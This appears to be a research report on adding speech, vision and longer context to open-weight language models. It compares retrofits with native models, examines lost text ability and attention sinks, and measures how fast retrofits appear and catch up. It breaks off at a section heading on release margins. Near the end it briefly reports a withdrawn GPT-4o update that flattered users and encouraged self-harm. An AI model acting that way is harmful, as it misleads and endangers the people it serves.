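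Most of the drop on puzzles comes from one type, web of lies. These puzzles give a series of claims, such as one person saying that another lies, and ask whether the last person tells the truth. Qwen2.5-Omni solved 89.6% of them as text and 52.0% as speech, where random guessing would score 50%. *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026) found the same pattern in a Qwen model and in Microsoft's Phi-4. Without these puzzles, the Qwen model did 1.9 points better with speech than with text, and Phi-4's drop shrank from 13.1 points to 3.9. Telling the models to list the people first raised their spoken scores on these puzzles by 16.4 and 24.4 points, which suggests that they had heard the names but lost track of who said what.

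Hsu and colleagues looked for the cause inside Qwen2.5-Omni. Its internal vectors for speech and text became similar in the middle layers, so the model seems to receive the words in a usable form. The difference appeared in the last layers. On questions that the model got right only from text, the correct answer had a smaller lead over the alternatives when the input was speech. Speech also takes more tokens than the same words in writing, and in those layers the model spread 90% of its attention over 3.7 times as many tokens. Changing the attention directly also changed the separation between possible answers, though not specifically in favour of the right one. Shortening the audio or merging its tokens fixed some of the errors.

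Real speech adds other problems. When *VākQA* (2026) replaced typed Telugu questions with spoken ones, Gemini did worse on 21.2% of them and better on 13.1%. For example, it named a festival when asked for the state fruit of Telangana. People also phrase things differently when they talk, which lowers accuracy even if every word is recognised correctly. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) found that rewriting text questions in a spoken style lowered accuracy by 9.7 points, compared with 3.0 points for adding typing errors.

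Training can remove much of the rest. The Qwen team found a substantial gap between Qwen3.5-Omni's answers to spoken and typed questions, so it trained the model to respond to the audio as it had responded to the text. Ultravox's distillation follows the same principle. Big Bench Audio has 1,000 questions, of which 250 are web-of-lies puzzles, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. Ultravox scored 97.0%, so even if all 30 of its errors were on those puzzles, it would still have solved 88% of them. Using an adapter therefore doesn't have to cause the drop, at least with a strong language model that reasons before answering.

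### Tone, emotion and other sounds

Billa defines the extra value of audio for a task as

surplus = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

where A is the audio, T its transcript, Y the correct answer and I the amount of information that one gives about the other. For a factual question the surplus is near zero. For sarcasm it should be large, and a model that uses the sound should beat a chain.

Ultravox did not match native voice models. It identified the emotion in 39.8% of clips from the television series *Friends*, compared with 51.8% for a chain of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B, in which the language model received only the transcript. The two systems use different language models, so the adapter isn't responsible for the whole difference. But the developers' own Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal also did worse than the chain, at 43.6% and 30.2%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash only matched it. Gemini was clearly better at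 detecting sarcasm, at 68.1% compared with 60.0% for the chain and 57.7% for Ultravox.

Ultravox's training does little to teach it to recognize tone. Distillation from the transcript sets the same target for the same words, whether they are spoken sincerely or sarcastically. A different target can train the adapter to detect other sounds. After the developer added noise recordings and a special output for unusable audio, version 0.6 detected more than 97% of recordings in a noise test, while version 0.5 detected none.

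Newer native models are much stronger in this area. On MMAU, which covers speech, music and sound effects, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scores 82.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 81.1 in the Qwen team's tests. On a separate music test, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scores 72.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 59.6. Ultravox's model cards give no MMAU score, so it is unknown how much of the native models' performance it recovers. An adapter like Ultravox is unlikely to match native models here with its present training method, but one trained on labelled sounds and emotions might come much closer.

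### Live conversation

A full-duplex system listens while it speaks. It has to tell a pause from the end of a turn, stop when someone interrupts, and give short signals such as "mm-hm" without taking over.

Chen, He and colleagues gave a frozen Qwen3-Omni the ability to listen and speak at the same time. The model already understood speech but could only take turns. Every 80 milliseconds, their system reads new audio and outputs one token, which may be part of a word, a pause or a signal to start or stop talking. Fixed rules block inconsistent choices, such as outputting a word when the system should be silent. The team trained 97 million parameters in 30.5 hours on one Nvidia B200 chip, plus 2.65 hours for the voice, not counting data generation. The voice component is based on PersonaPlex, Nvidia's fine-tune of Moshi, so the retrofit also benefits from Moshi's 7 million hours of audio.

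The first four measures below come from Full-Duplex-Bench and the last from InteractionBench, which has 50 spoken tasks.

| System | Cuts in during a pause | Replies when the user finishes | Delay | Relevance after an interruption (0–5) | Spoken tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moshi | 98% | 94% | 0.27 s | 0.8 | 6% |
| PersonaPlex | 66% | 99% | 0.07 s | 4.2 | 18% |
| Freeze-Omni | 48% | 34% | 0.95 s | 3.6 | 8% |
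| Adapted Qwen3-Omni | 27% | 100% | 0.44 s | 2.7 | 26% |
| GPT-Realtime | 12% | 100% | 1.47 s | 3.9 | 70% |

The adapted Qwen3-Omni beats the native Moshi on everything except speed. PersonaPlex gives more relevant replies after an interruption and trails by only four of 50 spoken tasks. During development, adding room noise lowered the score of a version trained on clean audio from 4.31 to 1.10 on a five-point scale, and the team had to train the parts that process audio to recover the loss.

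Outsiders can also add turn-taking to a chain. In *TurnBench* (2026), the best of 14 systems was a dedicated predictor of when people will speak, which detected 84.5% of turn endings and 94.5% of interruptions. *SoulX-Duplug* (2026) added its own turn-taking module to a chain built around Qwen2.5-7B, and the resulting system had the lowest average delay in Chinese and the second-lowest in English. *DuplexCascade* (2026) reports that its chain made the most accurate turn-taking decisions of the open systems it tested.

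A chain or adapter can also keep a strong language model, which open models trained for live speech often lack. In Artificial Analysis (2026), Nvidia's Nemotron 3 VoiceChat scored 77.8% for conversational behaviour, compared with Moshi's 61.0%, but only 29.2% on Big Bench Audio.

The closed native models GPT-Realtime and Gemini Live complete 70% and 72% of InteractionBench's spoken tasks, compared with 26% for the adapted Qwen3-Omni. Much of that lead may come from their underlying language models, but nobody outside OpenAI and Google can test this by attaching an adapter to the same backbone. OpenAI has since released GPT-Realtime-2, which led the combined speech index that Artificial Analysis launched in June 2026.

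## How much text ability does a retrofit cost?

A retrofit that leaves the backbone frozen loses no text ability, because on text-only input the encoder and adapter do nothing and the unchanged weights produce the same outputs as before. Retrofits that retrain the language model lose some text ability, mainly in following exact instructions and solving problems step by step, but they retain factual knowledge well. Developers' own vision models show similar losses. Lengthening the context window can reduce text ability very little, although one community extension seriously damaged it.

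Freezing a model guarantees unchanged text ability only on prompts without images. Image vectors can make a frozen model answer without reasoning, as they did after the first stage of Lee and colleagues' adapter training.

### Text scores of released vision models

In *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) took the language models out of released vision models and compared each one with a text-only model from the same family, using only text tests. Their main test, IFEval, has 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. GSM8K has school maths problems, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU has exam questions in many subjects. The table gives the vision model's score minus the text model's, in points.

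| Vision model | Type | Text model | IFEval | GSM8K | GPQA | MMLU | BoolQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL3.5 | Retrofit | Qwen3-8B | −1.8 | −1.5 | −0.6 | +3.0 | +7.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | Native | Qwen3-8B | −5.4 | −2.1 | −1.9 | +1.6 | +6.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Retrofit | Qwen2-7B | −7.9 | −11.9 | −8.4 | −2.3 | +0.1 |
| InternVL3 | Retrofit | Qwen2.5-7B | −8.9 | −12.5 | −7.1 | +3.0 | +4.5 |
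| Qwen2.5-VL | Native | Qwen2.5-7B | −9.6 | −14.3 | −9.8 | −2.1 | −1.2 |
| Molmo2-O | Native | Olmo-3-7B | −18.7 | −42.7 | −10.6 | 0.0 | −1.5 |

The paper's table gives Molmo2-O's change from Olmo-3 on GPQA as −19.7, but that figure relies on a published score for Olmo-3. Running both models in the same way gives −10.6.

Retrofits usually lose no more than the native model on the same backbone. On Qwen3-8B, the retrofit MiniCPM-V 4.5 lost 4.4 points on IFEval, slightly less than the native Qwen3-VL. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, Ovis2-8B lost 17.9 points, nearly twice as much as Qwen2.5-VL. Idefics3, a retrofit of Llama 3.1 8B, lost 22.7 points, the most among the 17 pairs that Choi and colleagues tested. The smallest differences could be due to chance. InternVL3.5 failed 43 prompts that Qwen3-8B had passed and passed 33 that Qwen3-8B had failed, a net loss of ten.

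Many of the new failures are simple. One model cut short an essay that should have been 1,200 words long, and another wrote "My answer" where the prompt required "My answer is maybe". Of the 91 prompts that Qwen2.5-VL newly failed, 28 involved a punctuation rule, usually the ban on commas.

Choi and colleagues therefore describe the loss as a loss of exact formatting, but this description is probably too narrow. They scored GSM8K with a flexible method of finding the final answer, and three of the models still lost 12 to 14 points. Qwen2.5-VL also lost 7.4 points on MMLU-Pro, a version of MMLU that requires more reasoning. Coding and long-document retrieval showed no general decline.

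A bigger uncertainty is whether the vision models were built from the text models they are compared with. If a team starts from a pretrained model and does its own instruction tuning, the gap includes differences in tuning as well as the effect of vision training. Tuning differences may explain some of the gains. InternVL3 scored 21.4 points higher than its text model on short programming problems, and Qwen3-VL-2B scored 27.5 points higher on GSM8K. Vision training is unlikely to have produced either improvement. The scores are good evidence of what a user loses by switching from the text model to the vision model, but weaker evidence of what vision training did.

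### Attention sinks

Choi and colleagues trace the losses to attention sinks. Each layer of a language model runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, so models learn to put the surplus on a token near the start of the text, called the sink. If training weakens the sink, the surplus spreads over other tokens and may make it harder for the model to track words closely, as it must to follow exact instructions.

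Their measure, Sink Strength, needs only the text model:

S = median of ln(a / (1 − a))

where a is the share of attention that a head gives to its sink. The median covers all the heads in roughly the last ten layers, over 15 short prompts, and takes about eight seconds to compute for a 7-billion-parameter model. Qwen3-8B has S = 2.36, which corresponds to 91% of attention on the sink. Qwen2.5-7B has 1.18 (76%) and Olmo-3 has 0.24 (56%).

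The same paper derives how much of the sink can survive training. Let G be a head's value of ln(a / (1 − a)) before vision training, and B the most that training changes the difference between the sink's attention score and any other token's. The share of attention that ends up away from the sink is then at most

e^(B − G) / (1 + e^(B − G))

The median values for Qwen3-VL are G = 2.36 and B = 2.06, which give a limit of about 43%. The medians for Qwen2.5-VL are 1.18 and 5.01, which give a limit of 98% and leave the sink almost unprotected. After vision training, the first token received 70% of attention in Qwen3-VL and 3% in Qwen2.5-VL.

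The likely reason for the difference in B is how the models compute queries and keys. A query is q = Wξ, where W is a weight matrix and ξ the token's internal vector, and keys have the same form. If training changes W by ΔW, the query or key changes by ΔWξ, which is larger when ξ is larger. Sink tokens contain a few enormous values, so a small change in the weights can shift their scores a lot. Qwen3 rescales each head's queries and keys separately:

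q → γ · q / RMS(q)

where RMS(q) is the root mean square of the numbers in q, and γ is a set of learned scaling factors. The size of ξ cancels out. Qwen2.5 has no such step. Olmo-3 has one but divides by a single RMS for all the heads in a layer, which shrinks heads whose values are small compared with the others'. Many of its heads therefore have a weak sink before vision training even begins.

The rank correlation between Sink Strength (S) and IFEval loss is 0.97 across the six main pairs, but those pairs have only four different values of S because some share a text model. Across all 17 pairs the correlation is 0.88, and 13 of those pairs use Qwen models. Ovis2-8B has the same S as InternVL3 but lost twice as much, while Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B has a middling S of 1.66 and gained 1.7 points. Qwen3 also differs from Qwen2.5 in its training data and much else, so Qwen3's better results may not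 come from the rescaling.

The strength of the attention sink that remains after training also corresponds poorly to the loss in text ability. LLaVA-OneVision still puts half of its attention on the first token and InternVL3 puts almost none there, yet their drops in IFEval score differ by one point.

### Images compared with more text

Any further training can damage a finished model, so isolating the effect of images requires a comparison with further training on text. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, the Qwen team's long-context version of the same text model, allows that comparison. It matches the ordinary version on IFEval, while the vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scores 9.6 points lower. On GSM8K, the long-context model gained 5.5 points and the vision model lost 14.3. Both declined on GPQA, the long-context model by 4.0 points and the vision model by 9.8.

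In the later layers, the vision model's query weights had typically moved 4.4 times as far from the original as the long-context model's. But the size of the change isn't the only thing that matters. When Choi and colleagues added random noise to Qwen2.5-7B, matched in size to the vision model's changes, its IFEval score fell from 72.1 to 10.7.

For a closer comparison, they also trained two copies of Qwen2.5-3B with the same number of steps, batch size and learning rate. One copy trained on instructions about images and the other on general text instructions from the Tülu dataset.

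| Steps | Image training: S | Image training: IFEval | Text training: S | Text training: IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.41 | 59.9 | 0.41 | 59.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 36.8 | 0.65 | 53.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.24 | 39.7 | 0.58 | 54.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 43.6 | 0.58 | 55.8 |

Image training lowered the IFEval score by 16 points, and text training lowered it by 4. Some of that difference may come from the quality of the instructions, since training on general text instructions is practice for IFEval.

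The timing of the loss doesn't fit the sink explanation well. IFEval fell by 23 points in the first 1,000 steps, while the sink grew stronger. Then the sink weakened and IFEval partly recovered. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and treat Sink Strength as a predictor of a training run's final result, not of when the loss occurs. Sink Strength looks useful for choosing a backbone, but there is little evidence that weak sinks cause the loss.

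### Short tasks after context extension

Xu and colleagues tested their UltraLong models and two earlier community extensions on ordinary short tasks, including MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The average score also includes MMLU-Pro.

| Model | Backbone | MMLU | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 64.8 | 47.2 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 61.5 |
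| UltraLong, 1M version | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0 | 55.1 | 79.5 | 68.3 | 62.5 |
| UltraLong, 4M version | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.1 | 50.9 | 77.7 | 67.7 | 61.0 |
| ProLong | Llama 3 8B | 65.2 | 17.2 | 71.1 | 10.4 | 40.8 |
| Gradient | Llama 3 8B | 48.3 | 15.1 | 53.2 | 36.0 | 37.4 |

UltraLong kept its backbone's ability on short-context tasks. Its instruction tuning included maths and code, which probably explains the gain on MATH and could hide a small loss from the context extension.

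The low averages of ProLong and Gradient overstate their losses, because both started from Llama 3, not Llama 3.1. ProLong's low scores also seem to come mostly from its instruction tuning. Gao and colleagues started from Meta's tuned version of Llama 3, and their own tuning on general conversations could easily have replaced much of what Meta had taught it about answering maths and coding questions. ProLong's MMLU score is close to the 66.5 they report for the pretrained Llama 3 8B. Gradient's is about 18 points below that figure, so its extension probably damaged the model's knowledge.

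Gao and colleagues measured the loss of text ability from context extension more directly, by testing the pretrained model on five short tasks before any instruction tuning. The original model averaged 66.0. Changing the position encoding without any training lowered the average to 64.0, and an earlier recipe by Fu and colleagues lowered it to 63.5. After 5 billion tokens of training on the Gao team's best data mixture, the average was 65.5, and the GSM8K score had risen from 44.7 to 46.6.

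The average depended mostly on the short documents in the mixture. With the long documents held fixed, it ranged from 63.0 to 65.5 across different choices of short documents. Increasing the share of long documents steadily lowered the average. In the full 40-billion-token run, short-task scores dropped at the start of each stage and then gradually recovered, so stopping early may leave a model with more damage than finishing the run would.

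### Mixing in text

Text data is also the best-supported remedy for lost text ability in vision retrofits. In *MLAN*, Tu, Ni and colleagues (2025) added vision to the pretrained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first trained only a projector, then trained on 186,000 instructions and varied the share that were text-only.

| Text-only share | Text average, 3B | Image average, 3B | Text average, 8B | Image average, 8B |
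| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before instruction tuning | 58.8 | 42.6 | 66.5 | 49.6 |
| 6% | 58.7 | 57.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 |
| 25% | 63.2 | 58.6 | 67.8 | 62.6 |
| 75% | 64.5 | 59.1 | 71.6 | 62.3 |

Training on a higher share of text improved text scores and barely lowered image scores, even though the models saw far fewer images. It also reduced the compute needed for training, because each image takes up 576 tokens. The mixture with 75% text used 60 million tokens, compared with 117 million for the one with 6%.

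Some large losses don't show up in the averages. On CosmosQA, which tests common-sense reading, the 8B model fell from 76.7 to 59.5 with 6% text and to 64.4 with 25%, but stayed at 76.7 with 75%. The overall gains probably came largely from starting with pretrained models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. If the starting model is already tuned, text data should prevent losses but not raise scores above the original.

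Heavier vision training shows the same pattern. In *Learning Vision-Language Alignment in Unified LLMs with 24 Text Tokens per Image*, Irmiger, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught Llama 3.2 3B to read and generate images as tokens. They compared mixtures with 60%, 80% and 90% image tokens, each containing about 24 billion image tokens. Adding more text preserved more of the model's language ability but required more training, with about 40 billion total tokens at 60% images compared with 27 billion at 90%. In longer runs with 80% and 90% images, text scores dropped sharply at first, then levelled off and recovered slightly as the learning rate decreased.

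### Smaller updates and merged weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits how much training can change the model. It keeps each weight matrix W fixed and learns a small addition:

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 16, BA has about 131,000 trainable numbers, or 0.8% as many as W. A user can also switch BA off for text-only prompts, which restores the original model exactly. With an image in the prompt, BA is active and can still do harm. Choi and colleagues list LoRA among the partial remedies, but their main comparison includes only models whose developers updated the backbone itself, so it doesn't measure how much LoRA would save.

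Merging tries to repair the model after training by combining its weights with those of the text model. The simplest form is a weighted average:

W = (1 − λ)W_vision + λW_text

None of seven merging methods restored Qwen2.5-VL's IFEval score. Only the two mildest, giving the text model a 5% weight and averaging the two models equally, avoided substantial further losses. More aggressive methods lowered the score by tens of points.

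Adding Qwen3's rescaling of queries and keys to a finished model doesn't work either. When Choi and colleagues added it to Qwen2.5-3B before vision training, the model scored 11 on IFEval at the first checkpoint, compared with 59.9 for the original model. A model apparently has to be pretrained with the rescaling, so developers who don't pretrain their own models have to choose a backbone that already has it if they want its possible protection.

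### Tasks that need both sight and reasoning

A user who keeps the original text model can use it for every prompt that has no image. The retrofitted model's loss of text ability then matters only for tasks that need both vision and careful reasoning.

Suppose a retrofit reads 80% of diagrams correctly and its backbone can solve 90% of the problems they contain. If the errors are independent, it solves 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the tasks. If vision training lowers the backbone's accuracy by 12.5 points, as much as InternVL3 lost on GSM8K, the retrofit solves only 62%. A frozen model that kept its full reasoning ability would match that by reading only 69% of the diagrams correctly. This may help explain why Molmo2-8B didn't clearly beat the frozen Qwen3-8B adapter in the share recovered on exam questions.

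There is little direct evidence. In experiments by Tu and colleagues, raising the share of text in the training data from 6% to 25% lifted the 8B model's MMMU score from 30.9 to 36.0, even though it was trained on fewer images. At 75% text, the score was 34.4. The 3B model scored about 29 with every mixture, perhaps because it was too weak to answer the questions.

Agents that work from screenshots may be affected more, because they must write every action in an exact format. If 5% of actions broke the format, only 36% of 20-step tasks would have no format errors, although many agent programs let the model try again. Choi and colleagues did not test tool use, so the size of this effect is unknown.

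Users can avoid part of the loss by having the vision model describe the image and the original text model reason from the description. This should work for a table or a printed maths problem. It would work less well for a crowded diagram, because the description may leave out details that turn out to matter only during the reasoning.

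## How long do retrofits take to appear and to catch up?

Outsiders have added image input or a longer context window to newly released models within days or weeks. Matching a native model is slower and depends heavily on the test. In the few cases with usable dates, it took from no time to more than a year.

These are two separate delays:

arrival delay = date of the first working retrofit − date of the backbone's release

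catch-up delay = date when a retrofit equals a native model on a named test − date of that native model's release

"Working" here means only that people can download the model and that it accepts the new kind of input. *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)* describes a community vision model that meets this definition and scores 52.0% on MMMU. In tests by Lee and colleagues, GLM-5.2, the text model it started from, scored 63.6% on MMMU without seeing the images. The settings differ, but the retrofit may be no better at MMMU than the text model.

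### Release dates

The dates without a day are accurate only to the month.

| Backbone | What appeared | Made by | Date | Time since the backbone's release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | The backbone itself | Developer | April 18, 2024 | – |
| Llama 3 | XTuner's vision model | Outsider | April 22, 2024 | 4 days |
| Llama 3 | qresearch's vision adapter | Outsider | April 25, 2024 | 7 days |
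| Llama 3 | Gradient's million-token version | Outsider | April 29, 2024 | 11 days |
| Llama 3 | Llama 3.1, 128,000 tokens | Developer | July 2024 | 3 months |
| Llama 3 | Llama 3.2 Vision | Developer | September 25, 2024 | 5 months |
| Llama 3 | ProLong | Outsider | October 2024 | Over 5 months |
| Qwen3 | The backbone itself | Developer | April 2025 | – |
| Qwen3 | InternVL3.5 | Outsider | August 2025 | 4 months |
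| Qwen3 | Qwen3-VL, largest version | Developer | September 2025 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The backbone itself | Developer | June 16, 2026 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Baseten's vision adapter | Outsider | By July 22, 2026 | At most 36 days |
| – | GPT-4o | Developer | May 13, 2024 | – |
| Llama 3.1 | LLaMA-Omni, speech | Outsider | September 2024 | 2 months |
| – | Moshi's weights | Developer | September 2024 | – |

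Llama 3 has the best-documented retrofit dates. Meta released the model on April 18, 2024, according to its licence (Meta, 2024). XTuner uploaded a vision adapter four days later, according to the upload history of *llava-llama-3-8b-v1_1*, and qresearch's *llama-3-vision-alpha* followed three days after that. The better-known LLaVA project released a Llama 3 version on May 10, 22 days after Meta's release, according to the release log in *LLaVA*.

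The context window grew just as fast. Gradient's *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-262k*, with about 32 times the original window, was online by April 25, and the million-token version followed on April 29. According to Ollama's *llama3-gradient* page, that last stage took 830 million training tokens, and the cloud company Crusoe Energy sponsored the compute.

For Qwen3, the four-month delay is an upper limit, because a smaller project may have added vision before InternVL3.5. Any arrival delay based on well-known models is likewise an upper limit, since hobbyist uploads are usually the earliest retrofits and the easiest to miss.

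The delay measured for the GLM-5.2 adapter depends heavily on which date counts as its arrival. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* (2026) dates the weights to June 16, and Baseten had announced its adapter by July 22, a delay of at most about five weeks. Lee and colleagues' paper on the adapter did not appear until October, so using the paper's date would give a delay of more than three months.

Baseten was probably even faster with the next version, GLM-5.3, which SemiAnalysis dates to August 14, 2026. Lee and colleagues tested their adapter for it with the random seed 20260904, which looks like a date. If it is, the adapter was ready about three weeks after the backbone.

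### When the retrofit comes first

XTuner's vision model came out five months before Meta's own, Llama 3.2 Vision, which a copy of Meta's model card in *Task1 only* dates to September 25, 2024. Gradient's million-token model came out almost three months before Llama 3.1, and InternVL3.5 about a month before Qwen3-VL.

During those months the catch-up delay was undefined rather than zero, because the developer had not yet released a version to compare the retrofit with. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 without vision, so a vision adapter for either model can still be compared only with some other native model.

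The catch-up delay starts when the developer's version appears, so it is zero if an earlier retrofit already equals that version. This may have happened with InternVL3.5-8B, which scores slightly higher than Qwen3-VL-8B on MMMU. Gradient's model also came out before the developer's version, Llama 3.1, but Llama 3.1 was much better at answering questions about long texts.

There is no reliable date for when a Llama 3 retrofit matched Llama 3.2 Vision. The first uploads show that outsiders began releasing retrofits early, but establishing when one caught up would require scores from the same test under similar conditions.

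### When retrofits caught up

| Native model | Test | Retrofit | Catch-up delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MMMU | InternVL3.5-8B | None |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HELMET average | ProLong | Under 3 months |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Average of 11 image tests | Molmo2-8B | About 3 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MMMU-Pro | GLM-5.2 with adapter | 8 to 9 months |
| GPT-4o-Audio | VoiceBench | Ultravox on GLM 4.6 | Over 16 months from GPT-4o's announcement |
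| Kimi K2.6 | MMMU-Pro | GLM-5.3 with adapter | Still behind after 5 months |

A different test would change several of these rows. ProLong, which Gao and colleagues published in October 2024, matched Llama 3.1 8B on HELMET but not on RULER. Molmo2-8B matched Qwen3-VL-8B on the image average but was far behind it on MMMU and BLINK. A retrofit can therefore catch up with a model in about three months on one measure and still trail the same model on another.

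A catch-up delay is also a poor measure of how long the work took. Gao and colleagues built ProLong on the original Llama 3, so they could have started before Llama 3.1 existed. Ai2 built Molmo2 on Qwen3, which came out about six months before the 8B version of Qwen3-VL was released in October 2025.

The comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small closed model from Anthropic, can be split into two parts. Anthropic released it on October 15, 2025, according to the model table published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Baseten says its adapter made GLM-5.2 equivalent to that model on MMMU-Pro, at 55%. The time from one release to the other is

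time until the backbone existed + time to add vision = 244 days + at most 36 days

At least 87% of the delay passed before GLM-5.2 was released. An adapter on an older backbone, such as GLM-5 from February 2026, might have caught up sooner. The match is also only on MMMU-Pro, where GLM-5.2 does fairly well without the images.

Kimi K2.6 has been harder to match. Moonshot released it on April 20, 2026, and in October the GLM-5.3 adapter still trailed it by more than 16 points on MMMU-Pro. Work on the adapter itself had barely changed the score since July. GLM-5.2 rose from the 55% Baseten announced to 56.8% in the paper, which is within the margin of error. Moving to GLM-5.3 added another 6 points.

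The first open speech models came about four months after GPT-4o, but that interval doesn't show how long retrofits take to appear or to catch up. GPT-4o wasn't their backbone, and Moshi and LLaMA-Omni scored far below GPT-4o-Audio on VoiceBench. Ultravox on GLM 4.6 matched GPT-4o-Audio, but no earlier than September 30, 2025, when Z.ai released GLM 4.6. The delay is about a year if counted from October 2024, when OpenAI opened GPT-4o's audio mode to outside developers, and longer if counted from GPT-4o's release. Another retrofit may have matched GPT-4o-Audio earlier.

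### Why Epoch AI's four months measure something else

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months on average, using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model at that time was not significantly better.

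"Not significantly better" is a generous criterion. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. Requiring the open model's main estimate to be higher would raise the average lag to six months. The gap on the index averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

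Epoch's lag estimate compares complete models from different companies. Some of the open models, including Kimi K2.6, are natively multimodal, so a developer that releases one shortens the lag without retrofitting anything.

A general index can also miss a lack of vision. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and finds that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 had no image input, so a user who needed to read a diagram was much further behind than 3.4 months.

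The lag also differs by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later estimates of 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities and about 7 months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of furniture assembly. Epoch warns that its four-month figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. It also notes that some companies hosting open models may run them poorly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.

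Epoch's lag affects how soon a retrofit can match a closed native model, because outsiders first need a strong enough backbone. In the Haiku case, waiting for that backbone accounted for most of the delay. But the lag can't be used as an estimate of the catch-up delay, which also depends on the added capability and how well outsiders can train it.

### What makes retrofits faster

The earliest Llama 3 vision models needed little more than a short training run because they used existing encoders and data. XTuner's *llava-llama-3-8b-v1_1-pth* lists CLIP, a vision encoder OpenAI released in 2021, and two existing datasets. qresearch's *llama3-vision-alpha* describes a model built with the public SigLIP encoder and 595,000 image-caption pairs from the LLaVA project. A user in the discussion thread *bunch of questions* describes the encoder and language model as frozen, with only the projection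 trained, and puts the release at about 40 megabytes.

A finished adapter may also work on the backbone's successor. qresearch applied its Llama 3 adapter to Llama 3.1 8B and described no new training. It calls the result, *llama-3.1-8B-vision-378*, a "slapped-together release" and gives no scores, so the release is weak evidence that the transfer worked well. If such transfers are reliable, a retrofit for a minor backbone update could be ready in the time it takes to upload a file.

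Published recipes also help other groups. *GLM-Local-Vision Checkpoint (Mixed Dataset Step 1000)* describes a separate GLM-5.2 projector for screenshots and app interfaces, trained by following the Baseten team's method.

With a strong teacher model, developers don't have to write the training data themselves, but they can't build the retrofit until the teacher is available. Baseten's adapter uses the encoder from Kimi K2.6, so the team could not have built it before April 20, 2026. That still left 57 days before GLM-5.2 came out. A retrofitter who depends on a native model for parts or training answers will usually start behind that model, but can be ready when the next text backbone appears.

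### What makes them slower

Large backbones are harder to train and run, but Gradient's extension of Llama 3 70B took only a little longer than the 8B version. A collection by rlliii (2024), in *Models*, already listed a million-token 70B model on May 5, 2024, six days after the 8B upload. However, Gradient had a sponsor for its compute, which few hobbyists have.

GLM-5.2 is about ten times larger again. The version in Baseten's *GLM-5.2-Vision (FP8)* is a download of about 757 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight 80-gigabyte H100 chips. To get around this, the maker of the screenshot adapter shrank the backbone to 194 gigabytes by keeping only 32 of its 256 experts, the sub-networks that each handle part of the model's work, and storing the remaining weights at lower precision. Such heavy cuts could easily damage the language model, so the smaller retrofit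 may also perform worse.

*GLM-5.2-TR3-Vision* uses milder compression, combining Baseten's encoder and projector with a version of GLM-5.2 that stores about 3 bits per weight. At that precision the language model needs roughly 280 gigabytes of memory, and the combined system's maker ran it on four workstation graphics cards with 384 gigabytes in total. Someone with far less hardware than Baseten could therefore use the adapter once others had trained it and compressed the language model.

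The software that runs a model can also delay a retrofit that is otherwise finished. *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)* produces about 80 tokens per second in vLLM, a program built for serving many users. A compressed edition of the same retrofit produces about 2 in the more general transformers library. At that speed, a 2,000-token answer takes almost 17 minutes instead of 25 seconds. Converting a retrofit to run in other programs is quick for smaller models and familiar designs. XTuner's *LLaVA-Llama-3-8B* collection included versions for several common programs by April 30, 2024, eight days after the first upload.

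### Too few cases for an average

The catch-up table has five completed cases, covering four native models and five tests. The average catch-up time is about 6 months, using the midpoint of each range and 16 months for voice, or about 3.5 months without the voice case. The arrival delays are more consistent, but more than half come from Llama 3, a small and very popular backbone that people were eager to modify.

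The cases also overrepresent successful retrofits. People rarely announce failed retrofits, and they may never retrofit an unpopular backbone. Retrofits that still trail natively trained models have no catch-up date, so an average of the completed cases leaves out the longest delays.

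## How large a margin should a releaser allow for retrofits?

The margin is the extra capability, beyond what the developer measured at release, that users may add. If a capability could help someone cause severe harm, the developer should assume that users will eventually add it at native quality. A smaller margin makes sense when the possible harm is limited, or when the developer has built the retrofit itself and found that it falls clearly short in the ability that matters.

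Developers have to choose the margin before release because nobody can take back published weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that developers can't make sure every copy receives a safety update.

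### What current guidance asks for

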